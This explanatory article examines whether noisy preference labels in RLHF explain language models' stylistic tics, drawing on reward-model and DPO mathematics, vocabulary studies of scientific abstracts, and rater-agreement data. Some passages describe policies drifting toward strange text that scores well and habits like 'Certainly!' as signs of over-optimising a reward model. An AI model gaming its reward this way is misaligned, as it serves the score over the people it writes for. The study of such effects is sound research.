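# Noisy preference labels and the stylistic tics of language models

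## What stylistic tics are and how preference training works

Large language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The assistants that companies build from them have a recognisable style. They overuse certain words (most famously "delve"), put headings on three-sentence answers, and fall back on phrases such as "Certainly!" or the contrast "not X but Y". A stylistic tic is a word, phrase or format that recurs even though the content and occasion give little reason to use it.

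The cause of models' tics is unsettled. One explanation is that developers pay people to compare responses and use their judgments in training, but some of those judgments are mistaken. If the mistakes favour a stylistic habit, training may reward that habit along with good content.

### Why frequency is not enough

*Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or discourse pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". An observer has to see the pattern repeatedly, across comparable contexts or within one long conversation, so a single "delve" does not qualify.

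A high count also doesn't prove that a phrase is a tic. An article on contract law has to repeat "consideration" dozens of times, and reassurance may suit someone who has just described a bereavement. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), an account of creature words in its models' answers, lists pigeons among the tics but treats most uses of "frog" as legitimate. It is more useful to compare the count with counts from other text that has the same purpose and audience.

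Wu and colleagues therefore propose two measures. Response incidence is the share of responses in which a pattern occurs. Contextually unwarranted incidence is the share in which it occurs and an annotator judges at least one occurrence unnecessary or inappropriate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "it is important to note" and "dosage" each appear in 300 of 1,000 answers to medical questions. Both have a response incidence of 0.30. If annotators find the phrase unwarranted in 240 answers and the word unwarranted in 5, the unwarranted incidences are 0.24 and 0.005, and only the phrase looks like a tic. The second measure is harder to obtain, because a word-matching script can't produce it and annotators may disagree about what a passage needed. Response length confounds both measures, because a longer response gives every pattern more chances to appear.

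### From text predictor to assistant

Training starts with a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. It continues a text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that had gone through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

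OpenAI set the standard recipe for those later stages in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate chosen example responses. InstructGPT used about 10,000. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the data is now only prompts with good answers. Developers usually score only its predictions of the answer, so that it doesn't learn to produce the prompt. The model also learns any stylistic habits in the example answers.

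Next, the fine-tuned model produces a pair of responses to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. The record of that choice is called a preference label. The label only compares the two responses, so the preferred one may still be wrong or dull. Anthropic's early interface let raters mark the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, but the training data kept only which response they preferred, so slight and strong preferences were treated the same.

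Raters cannot score the millions of responses that the last stage of training may generate, so developers train a reward model to score them instead. This is usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, r, for a prompt and response. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert points out that this one number reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the rater's culture and the design of the rating screen.

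The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

The predicted probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it. For example, two answers to "How can I sleep better?" might be a warm one with a short list (A) and a plain sentence of advice (B). If the reward model scores them 1.5 and 0.7, the gap is 0.8, and the probability that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(-0.8)), or about 0.69. The model therefore predicts that about 31 raters in 100 will choose B, even though A has the higher score.

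Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the rater chose A and 1.17 if the rater chose B. Each choice also pushes on the score gap, in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the rejected response. A choice of A widens the gap with a push of 0.31, and a choice of B narrows it with a push of 0.69. If many people label the pair and 69 percent choose A, the pushes cancel and the gap stays at 0.8. With a single label, the direction in which the scores move depends on who happened to rate the pair.

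The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model, now called the policy, generates responses to a new set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT). The reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The score normally applies to the whole response, so a stock opening is reinforced along with the good advice that follows it.

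Left to itself, this process can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers restrain it with a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of the starting model. (KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.) Write p(y) for the policy's probability of producing response y, and p0(y) for the starting model's. Training then maximises the average, over the policy's own responses, of

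r(y) - β × log(p(y)/p0(y))

A smaller β lets the policy move further from where it began to get a higher score. With β at 0.1, a response that has become twice as likely incurs a penalty of 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07 reward units. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) give two reasons for the penalty in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. It stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers, and it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

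Current recipes have more steps than this. Tülu 3 used about a million examples for fine-tuning, then about a million preference pairs, and then a round of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Leading developers run many rounds of training, and other AI models now supply much of the preference data. Lambert estimates that a human label costs a dollar or more and a model's label less than a cent.

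### How DPO skips the reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, gets from preference pairs to a policy in one step. It relies on a piece of algebra. For any given set of scores, the policy that does best on the penalised objective above has an exact form:

p(y) = p0(y) × exp(r(y)/β)/Z

Here Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Solving for the score gives r(y) = β × log(p(y)/p0(y)) + β × log Z. The constant Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it vanishes from the score gap, and the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

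P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-β × [log(p(A)/p0(A)) - log(p(B)/p0(B))]))

This expression contains no separate reward, so developers can adjust the policy directly until the recorded choices are probable. The amount by which the policy has raised or lowered the probability of a response serves as its score. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has so far doubled the probability of the winner and halved that of the loser. The bracket is 2 × log 2, about 1.39, and the implied probability of the rater's choice is only 0.535, so this pair will keep pushing the policy in the same direction. A mislabeled pair pushes just as hard, and it affects the policy directly, without an intermediate model.

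### Label noise and systematic bias

Label noise is error in preference labels that would differ if someone repeated the labelling. Wang and colleagues quote a clear example from Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. The prompt asked how to study for a test efficiently. One response was a paragraph of usable advice, and the other read, in full, "That's a tough one." The label marks the second as better, perhaps because the rater misclicked. If ten more people compared the same pair, most would presumably choose the advice.

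Systematic bias is a consistent skew in the labels that more data of the same kind does not average out. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists verbosity bias, where longer answers look more helpful, among the common sources of error in preference data. If raters share that impression, relabelling the same pair or labelling more pairs repeats the bias.

Random variation in raters' choices averages out over many comparisons, but a consistent preference does not. If raters are indifferent to whether an answer opens with "Great question", and only one response in each pair has the opener, that response wins 50 percent of the time on average. The standard deviation is 5 percentage points across 100 pairs and half a percentage point across 10,000. If raters instead have a slight liking for the opener and choose it 55 percent of the time, its win rate stays near 55 percent however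 many pairs the developer buys.

Random labelling errors favour no particular feature on average, but they can still produce a consistent habit because developers train on one finite sample. A chance association is a link between a feature and the labels that exists only in the sample collected, and there are a great many words and formats that could line up with the labels by luck. If 1,000 irrelevant features each separated the two responses in 400 pairs, about two dozen would appear in the preferred response in at least 55 percent of those pairs by chance alone. Nothing in that sample distinguishes these features from ones that raters really like.

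The boundary between noise and bias is less clear in practice. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) models random label noise as arbitrary answers from raters who are tired, inattentive or confused about the task. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats the rater's condition as a source of bias, because raters who work under the same conditions may err in the same direction. Tiredness could plausibly add noise, if raters click at random, or bias, if they all skim and so favour whichever answer has bullet points.

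Labels also vary because annotators have different preferences. If one prefers detail and another prefers brevity, the label depends on which of them compares the two responses. For a reward model that gives each response a single score, this variation has much the same effect as noise, even though neither annotator made a mistake.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while data from AI raters has low noise and high bias. If that is right, the noise explanation fits human labels best, and replacing human raters with a model would reduce noise but increase bias.

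### The hypothesis

The noise explanation of stylistic tics is a chain of four claims.

1. Preference labels are noisy. Many record a choice that a second rater, or the same rater on another day, would not make.
2. The reward model picks up incidental features. In fitting those labels it gives a slightly higher score to some words, formats or phrases that merely happened to accompany the winning responses.
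3. Training amplifies them. The policy produces the favoured features more and more often, because each use earns a little extra score.
4. Reuse of outputs spreads them. Developers train later models partly on text from earlier ones, so a habit that began as an accident of one dataset becomes part of the examples for the next.

Under DPO the second and third claims merge, since the policy fits the labels itself.

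Other work makes points related to the second claim. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the datasets that developers use after the base-model stage "encode incidental patterns alongside intended ones". These patterns come from how developers assemble the data, however, and need not involve rater error. As a remedy, the forum post *Calibrating indifference* suggests that when two answers appear equally good, developers could train the model to give each of them half the time.

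Lambert counts "Certainly!" and "As an AI language model" among the signs that a developer has optimised too hard against a reward model. He leaves open which of three errors is to blame. Approximation error means the reward model cannot represent people's preferences, estimation error means it overfits the sample of labels, and optimisation error arises in training the policy. Under the noise hypothesis, the main cause is estimation error.

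The noisy-label hypothesis is fairly risky because every step in it has to hold. Labels might be very noisy, but the reward model might still average most of the noise away. Or a small accidental preference might survive in the scores, but the KL penalty might keep it from growing. If tics do come from chance associations, a fresh set of labels should produce different ones, and two developers who gathered their labels independently should not end up with the same tics unless one of them trained on the other's outputs or both trained on a common source. The main rival explanation is that raters and designers consistently favour these habits, as *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) argues for the em dash, in which case fresh labels would produce the same tics again.

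## Which words and formats language models overuse

If the noise explanation is right, tics should differ between independent developers and change with fresh labels. Counts of words and formats can test both predictions. Most early counts come from biomedical abstracts, because the PubMed database holds millions of short texts with the same purpose, and researchers wrote most of them before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

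### Excess words in scientific abstracts

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million PubMed abstracts for words whose use had risen sharply for no obvious reason. About 7,300 words were significantly more frequent in 2024 than in 2020. Juzek and Ward worked down from the largest increases, discarding words that science or world events explained, such as "omicron", until they had 50 unexplained words. An unexplained rise isn't enough to attribute a word to ChatGPT, since use of "mash" rose tenfold and it isn't a typical ChatGPT word. So they had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were also significantly more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the human ones, among them "delves", "underscores" and "surpasses".

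They then looked for the cause but could not confirm one. The 21 words were far rarer in news, Wikipedia and other scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's output, so ordinary training text probably doesn't explain their overuse. One theory was that "delve" came from raters in countries such as Nigeria, where the word is supposedly more common. They found no support for this in a collection of regional Englishes, but it has only about a million words for most varieties, which is a small sample for counting a rare word.

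Juzek and Ward found a more promising clue by comparing the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, which share an architecture. They measured each version's entropy, its average uncertainty about the next word, on ChatGPT's abstracts and human ones. The base model's entropy was nearly the same on both (1.633 and 1.616), but the chat version's was lower on ChatGPT's abstracts (0.886) than on human ones (1.051), meaning ChatGPT's style was more predictable for that version. This suggests that the later stages of training play a role, but the comparison can't separate fine-tuning from preference training, and the 21 words may have little effect on entropy measured over the whole text. An online experiment, in which people chose between abstracts with and without the words, was inconclusive, perhaps because participants were wary of "delve". A follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large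 Language Models* (2025), examines the influence of human feedback more directly.

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) looked for overused words without needing model-written samples. They borrowed their method from studies of excess deaths in the COVID pandemic. For each word, they calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contain it at least once, then extrapolated linearly from the 2021 and 2022 shares to get an expected share for 2024. They measured excess use by the gap between the observed and expected shares, which highlights common words, and by their ratio, which highlights rare ones.

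Across 15.1 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024, "delves" appeared 28 times as often in 2024 as expected, and "underscores" about 14 times as often. The excess use of "potential" involved far more abstracts, but few readers would notice it because the word's share was only 5.2 percentage points above expected. In all, 2024 had 454 excess words, of which 379 were style words, mostly verbs and adjectives. In 2021, at the height of the pandemic, there were 190, nearly all of them about the subject matter. New research topics are therefore unlikely to explain the 2024 jump.

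The gap also sets a minimum on how many abstracts a language model had touched. If "potential" turned up in 5.2 percent more abstracts than expected, and nothing else changed, a model must have worked on at least 5.2 percent of them. By combining many words, Kobak and colleagues raised the minimum to 13.5 percent. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, tightened the calculation. Suppose a share s of abstracts had a model's help, and a word appears in a share h of the unassisted abstracts and m of the assisted ones. The observed share f is then

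f = (1 - s) × h + s × m

and so s = (f - h)/(m - h). Nobody can observe m directly, but it can't exceed 1, so s is at least (f - h)/(1 - h). In December 2025 half of all abstracts contained "these", against an expected 33 percent. The minimum is 0.17/0.67, or about 25 percent. Using a large set of words and the full text of 1.19 million papers, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 89 percent of biomedical papers from that month show signs of a model's help.

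These figures describe a population of texts. About two thirds of the abstracts that contained "these" would have contained it anyway, so the word is almost no evidence about who wrote any one of them. The counts also cannot distinguish one model from another, or a model's edits from a person's own new habits. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) reports that people do pick up the words, even in speech. The straight-line projection also becomes less reliable with each year after 2022.

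Estimates of how much vocabulary has changed depend on how change is defined. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports significant changes in 9,353 of 71,993 words, while *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), which looks for shifts tied to the arrival of language models, reports slightly over a thousand. Both describe the same direction of change, with formal words such as "underscore" and "establish" becoming more common and plain ones such as "good" and "happen" becoming less common.

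The overused words tend to be formal, which noise alone doesn't easily explain, because chance associations should produce a more random mix of formal and plain words. But some of the formality may come from scientists asking models to polish their abstracts, which is a request for formal writing.

### Favourite words come and go

"Delve" was nearly absent from scientific papers before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025, according to *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), an analysis of 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, shows the same rise and fall for "delve", "intricate", "realm", "showcase" and "unveil".

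Published papers alone can't show whether giveaway words such as "delve" became less common because authors learned to delete them or because newer models produce fewer of them. *Beyond Via* (Geng, Dong and Poibeau, 2026) had successive models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic revise 2,000 abstracts from the months before ChatGPT. The newer models had largely stopped using "delve" and "intricate", so deletion by authors can't fully explain the decline. Newer models also overuse different words. When asked for titles, DeepSeek's models and GPT-5 nano tended to use "via" and "beyond", and in 2025 both words began to appear in real titles more often than expected.

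The vocabulary of Korean abstracts has changed in a similar way. Lee (2026) studied 398,296 of them in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*. The verb *sisahada* ("suggest") appeared in 21.4 percent of the 2026 abstracts, compared with an expected 5.3 percent, while words that had peaked in 2024 became less common. Lee also had five models write 1,437 abstracts for comparison. Three of the models were from OpenAI, one was from Anthropic and one was from a Korean developer. The Korean model, released in late 2024, used the words that peaked that year. Lee takes this as a sign that the vocabulary depends more on a model's generation than on its developer, though five models is a small sample.

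This turnover fits the noise explanation, but deliberate removal would produce the same pattern, and "delve" was well known enough that a developer might have targeted it. If Lee is right that models from different companies overuse the same words in a given year, independent noise at each company is a poor explanation, unless the shared words have a common source.

The broader style has changed less than the specific words models overuse. The CHI analysis attributes the "delve" spike to a single model generation, but the trend in the same papers towards denser word choice and a wider vocabulary did not reverse. A consistent preference for formal, dense prose could produce that pattern if chance or fashion determined which formal words were overused in a given year.

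### Telling one model's style from another's

A classifier can often identify which model wrote a response. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 responses each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 responses per model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing.

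To find out what the classifier relied on, the researchers retrained it on altered text. When they removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words, its accuracy was still 88.9 percent. When they also shuffled the letters, accuracy fell to 39.1 percent. In a separate test, they replaced all the ordinary text with a placeholder and kept only the headings, bold type, lists and code blocks, and accuracy was 73.1 percent. So the classifier identifies models mostly by their word choice, though it can often do so from layout alone.

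ChatGPT tended to open with "Certainly" and close with "Overall", and it put key points in bold under headings. Claude more often began with "According to the text" or "Based on the text", and it used plain lists. In a test with four smaller open models, asking for plain text reduced the accuracy of identifying which model wrote a response only from 96.3 to 91.4 percent.

Some of this signature exists before any rater is involved. The base versions of those four open models could be told apart 87.3 percent of the time. Formatting alone identified the base models only 38.5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, but it identified the finished assistants 77.7 percent of the time. Layout habits therefore probably come from later training, though some of the gap may be due to the task, since the base models were continuing web pages while the assistants were answering questions.

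The same classifiers can also show how similar models' styles are. When Sun and colleagues trained a classifier without Grok's responses and then tested it on them, it attributed 82.8 percent to ChatGPT. Classifiers trained without Claude or Gemini also tended to attribute those models' responses to ChatGPT. Training on another model's output can produce this kind of similarity. When the researchers fine-tuned two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy at telling the two apart dropped from 96.5 to 59.8 percent, where chance is 50 percent. Models can therefore have similar styles even if their developers' raters have different preferences.

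Geng and colleagues had less success with polished abstracts, where a four-way classifier was only about 60 percent accurate. They suggest that models from different developers may be growing more alike. Abstracts also leave less room for variation than free answers because they have no greetings or headings, so the two accuracies are not directly comparable.

Models from different companies overuse some of the same words. Every model that Geng and colleagues tested, except GPT-5 nano, strongly preferred "furthermore", and most used "the" and "of" less than human authors did. The clearest habits of individual models are in how they open and lay out their answers. These habits could be separate accidents, as the noise explanation holds, or could just as easily be house style, since each company chooses its own example answers and writes its own instructions for raters. Under either explanation,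 models could be identified from their text with the same accuracy.

### The "not X but Y" contrast

The contrast "not X but Y" is harder to count than single words, because people also need it for ordinary argument. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) applies the classical term for correcting one's own words to lines such as "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation". Boggia compared texts by three sizes of Claude with human writing in seven genres. In speeches, the models used this construction 33.5 times per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9 for human speakers. In informal question-and-answer writing, the models used it less than people did, 1.3 times against 8.2. The other five genres showed no clear difference.

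The evidence is weak. The speech sample had 17 passages by models and 19 by people, including Lincoln and Jefferson. Neither difference would be statistically significant after correcting for the seven genres tested. The counting script also makes errors. In a check on Italian text, 82 percent of its hits in model output were real instances, but only 17 percent of its hits in human writing were. If the English version makes similar errors, the human rates are inflated and the models' excess in speeches is larger than measured.

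Boggia blames promotional web text and raters who like confident phrasing, but this is a conjecture because the study did not compare a base model with its trained version. The study also tested several ways to reduce the figure in Italian, where the human rate is about 12 per 10,000 words in argument and 14 in oratory.

| Method | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|
| One-line instruction, argument | 56.9 | 17.2 |
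| One-line instruction, oratory | 39.6 | 10.9 |
| Keeping the best of six drafts | 59.9 | 20.9 |
| Rewriting the draft | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| DPO on 570 preference pairs | 60.3 | 68.9 |
| Fine-tuning on 797 plain responses | 75.4 | 1.7 |
| The fine-tuned adapter at three-quarters strength | 61.4 | 6.7 |

The rates are per 10,000 words. The tests used different prompts, and some used different models, so the "before" figures vary and small differences between methods mean little. The fine-tuning changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can scale up or down. At three-quarters strength, the rate in argument was 12.3, almost exactly the human level, but at one-quarter strength, the rate in promotional text rose from 68.5 to 96.0.

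After DPO, the model ranked the training pairs correctly but used the contrast slightly more often than before. One attempt with 570 pairs is weak evidence about DPO in general, but it is a reason not to assume that a model that has learned a preference will write accordingly. We also can't infer where the habit came from based on the remedies that worked. An instruction or a set of plain examples could suppress it whether it began by accident or because raters liked it.

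### Hard-to-read constructions and the newest models

A newer complaint is that AI prose has become hard to follow. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, gathered 120 conversations, 45 coding sessions and 980 essays from 14 models. They counted constructions that slow readers down, such as verbs made from nouns ("calendar it"), strings of three or more nouns, and relative clauses without "that". They also counted inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living subject, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail".

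The researchers compared the models with human writing and also translated each sentence into Japanese and back by machine. This keeps roughly the same content but changes the wording, so if a construction disappears, the model could have avoided it. For most of the nine recent large models, the difficult constructions became markedly rarer after translation. Machine translation makes any text somewhat plainer, but the effect was small or absent for the Llama models and the base version of Olmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

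All nine of those models also used inanimate subjects with animate verbs, and rare word pairs, more often than good student essays on the same assignments did. The models come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, so the habits are not limited to one developer. The strength of these habits varies a good deal, even within one company. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons. Among the Olmo models, the effect on rare word pairs was larger in the assistant than in the base model, and larger still in the version trained for reasoning.

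Clark and colleagues suspect that the cause is training on mathematics and code rather than anything to do with raters. Developers now train models heavily on these tasks, where a program checks the answer and nobody checks whether the prose is clear. If training also penalizes long answers, they expect models to favor compressed wording. To test this, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to turn descriptions of events into sentences. They rewarded it for correct sentences and, in some runs, subtracted a small penalty for each token. Each event allowed a shorter and a longer wording, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong".

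With a length penalty and no KL penalty, the model in every run ended up choosing the shorter wording almost every time. With neither penalty, both wordings earned the same reward, and the final share of short wordings ranged from 0 to 100 percent depending on the random seed. This small experiment on an artificial task produced both kinds of habit, those caused by a consistent pressure and those that arise by chance. It used no preference labels, so label noise is only one of the ways a model could acquire an arbitrary tic.

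Wu and colleagues surveyed eight developers' models up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of current releases. Published studies mostly test older models. For newer ones, there are developers' own descriptions and users' posts, which seldom include the full prompt and output. Some users found GPT-6 Astra's prose dense and tiring, while others praised it. Clark and colleagues provided some of the missing measurements later in October, but their sample had no GPT-6 model, and they did not count stock openings or headings.

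Model names are also unreliable identifiers. Wu and colleagues note that on 25 September 2026 Xiaomi replaced the model behind its MiMo-V2.6-Pro service without changing the name. They recommend that anyone counting tics record the exact version and date, give each model the same tasks, and distinguish its default style from any style requested in the prompt. Without those controls, an apparent difference between two developers' models may come from the prompts or from an unannounced update.

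## How much human raters agree and how noisy their labels are

The noise explanation assumes that preference labels are unreliable. Researchers usually measure reliability with an agreement rate, the share of response pairs on which two judgments favour the same response. Pure guessing produces a rate of 50 percent.

### Who agrees with whom

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset has one of the lowest published agreement rates. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63 percent of the time. Anthropic spot-checked workers' writing rather than selecting them for agreement, assuming that people who write well and hold interesting conversations also judge well. It mostly let workers decide what "helpful" meant. When it reviewed its busiest workers, about 20 people accounted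 for about 80 percent of the data, so one person's taste could affect many labels.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. OpenAI screened these contractors, who numbered about 40, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat. Screening may not explain the agreement rate, because a separate group that took no screening test agreed 77.3 percent of the time. In earlier research on summaries, even researchers agreed with each other on only 73 percent of pairs.

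How much raters agree also varies with the question they are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed more when they judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they gave one overall preference, presumably because an overall preference also depends on how each person weighs the two.

More recent datasets fall in a similar range. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts independently judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) gave its raters a rubric for legal answers and rechecked 5 percent of its 1,331 pairs, or fewer than 70. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 of their own comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response 68 percent of the time. Differences between people can't explain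 the inconsistency, though some participants may have changed their answer to "about the same" rather than to the other response.

The papers on Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets report a weighted kappa instead of a raw agreement rate. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) got 0.489 from the raw judgments in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They then kept the three most similar judgments for each pair, dropped the 10 percent of pairs where those three were far apart, and dropped the 22 percent whose average was no preference. Kappa rose to 0.878. Similar filtering in *HelpSteer2* (2024) raised kappa for helpfulness ratings from 0.465 to 0.706. A high published figure, such as the 0.890 in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), is therefore hard to compare with a raw agreement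 rate. This filtering removes a lot of random error but keeps any bias the raters share.

### From agreement to error

Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each rater misses it with probability e, independently of the other. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = (1 - e) × (1 - e) + e × e = 1 - 2e(1 - e)

Solving for the error rate gives

e = (1 - sqrt(2 × P(agree) - 1))/2

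Agreement of 63 percent then implies that each rater errs about 24 percent of the time, and agreement of 73 percent implies about 16 percent.

| Data | Who is compared | Agreement | Implied error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Researcher with crowdworker | 63% | 24.5% |
| InstructGPT, training raters | Rater with rater | 72.6% | 16.4% |
| InstructGPT, separate group | Rater with rater | 77.3% | 13.1% |
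| *Safe RLHF*, overall preference | Rater with rater | 61.7% | 25.9% |
| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness only | Rater with rater | 69.0% | 19.2% |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* | Expert with expert | 71.4% | 17.3% |
| *LegalRewardBench* | Rater with rater | about 80% | 11.3% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Rater with self, three days later | 68.0% | 20.0% |

These error rates depend on assumptions that often fail, such as the assumption that both raters are equally error-prone. If Anthropic's researchers were always right, its crowdworkers' error rate would be 37 percent. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) cites the same 63 percent agreement as background to an experiment with deliberately corrupted labels, and puts the noise in HH-RLHF at only 10 to 15 percent. That looks too low, because two raters who each err on 15 percent of pairs can disagree on at most 30 percent of them,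 and the researchers and crowdworkers disagreed on 37 percent.

The formula also assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose instead that raters are always right on 26 percent of pairs and toss a coin on the other 74 percent. Agreement is 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.5, which is again 63 percent, but the average error rate is now 37 percent. Whenever error rates vary from pair to pair, the formula underestimates the average error rate.

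Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, allow for this variation. They write p for the probability that an undistracted rater prefers a response, and ε for the probability that something flips the label on that particular pair. The recorded label then favours the response with probability

(1 - ε) × p + ε × (1 - p)

When ε is 0.5, this equals 0.5 for any value of p, so the label carries no information. Xu and colleagues estimate ε from the length of the responses, how predictable their text is, and the gap between their scores. They assume that long or convoluted responses are harder to judge.

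Estimating the error rate from agreement also assumes that raters make mistakes independently, which is not always true. Hosking et al. (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had models write more and less assertive outputs, and found that assertiveness changed how many factual errors raters perceived. If two raters both trust a confident but wrong answer, their agreement lowers the estimated error rate.

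A model can predict raters' choices more often than the raters agree with each other, although *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats its 71.4 percent agreement as a ceiling. A mistake by either rater can make two raters disagree, but a perfect model would mismatch a label only when the rater who gave it made a mistake. If raters make mistakes 17 percent of the time, that model would match 83 percent of single labels. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the raters they learned from 72.4 percent of the time, about as often as those raters agreed with each other, but by the same calculation about 84 percent was possible.

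### Raters who did not notice a swapped choice

To test how firmly raters hold their preferences, Wenbin Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each compared 20 pairs of short responses from HH-RLHF. After half of these choices, Wu showed participants the chosen response alone on a new page and asked why they had preferred it. Four of those ten times, he secretly showed the rejected response instead. Participants missed 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people noticed none.

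Some participants defended a response they had just rejected. One had chosen an explanation of how the Devil came to share a name with the planet Venus, but then praised the swapped response as specific and accurate, although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. In 42 cases, the stated reasons matched the swapped response. In another 69, they matched the response the participant had originally chosen, which suggests some memory of that choice. Most of the rest were too vague to match either response.

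The 91 percent is not an error rate for ordinary labelling, where nobody swaps responses and professional raters often see both responses throughout. Participants' choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1 percent of the time, which is more direct evidence of noise. If the old and new raters were equally error-prone, each would be wrong on about 33 percent of pairs. But the original crowdworkers probably made fewer errors, because they had written the prompts themselves and knew what they were asking for. If the original labels are wrong 24 percent of the time, the new participants were wrong about 38 percent of the time.

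### Careless slips and estimates of dataset noise

Some labels are mistakes, such as the preference for "That's a tough one" over usable study advice. Developers can catch some careless raters with attention checks. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of its 972 main judgments because of failed checks, incomplete pairs or other odd behaviour.

In *Secrets of RLHF*, Wang and colleagues looked for wrong labels in HH-RLHF by training ten reward models on it, each with the data in a different order, and averaging their scores. The average favoured the rejected response in about 25 percent of the training pairs. They then had GPT-4 relabel a separate validation set. Among the 500 pairs where the reward models' scores most strongly contradicted the original label, GPT-4's label matched the original only 16.4 percent of the time. Many of those original labels are probably wrong, though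 GPT-4 and the reward models could share a bias.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated noise in five public datasets with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Humans and AI | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | Humans | 3.58% |
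| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | Humans | 38.97% |
| SHP | Humans | 47.77% |

The 39 percent figure for HH-RLHF probably overstates the noise. Pan and colleagues' program checked each of the 321,600 responses in the dataset's 160,800 training pairs without comparing it with the other response in its pair. A good response that was rejected in favor of a better one could therefore be counted as mislabeled.

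The low figures don't prove that the labels are accurate, because a method that looks for irregular errors can easily miss systematic ones. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that an independent reward model often disagreed with the labels in UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. Wu also describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that went unnoticed for months. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

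### Why close pairs leave room for style

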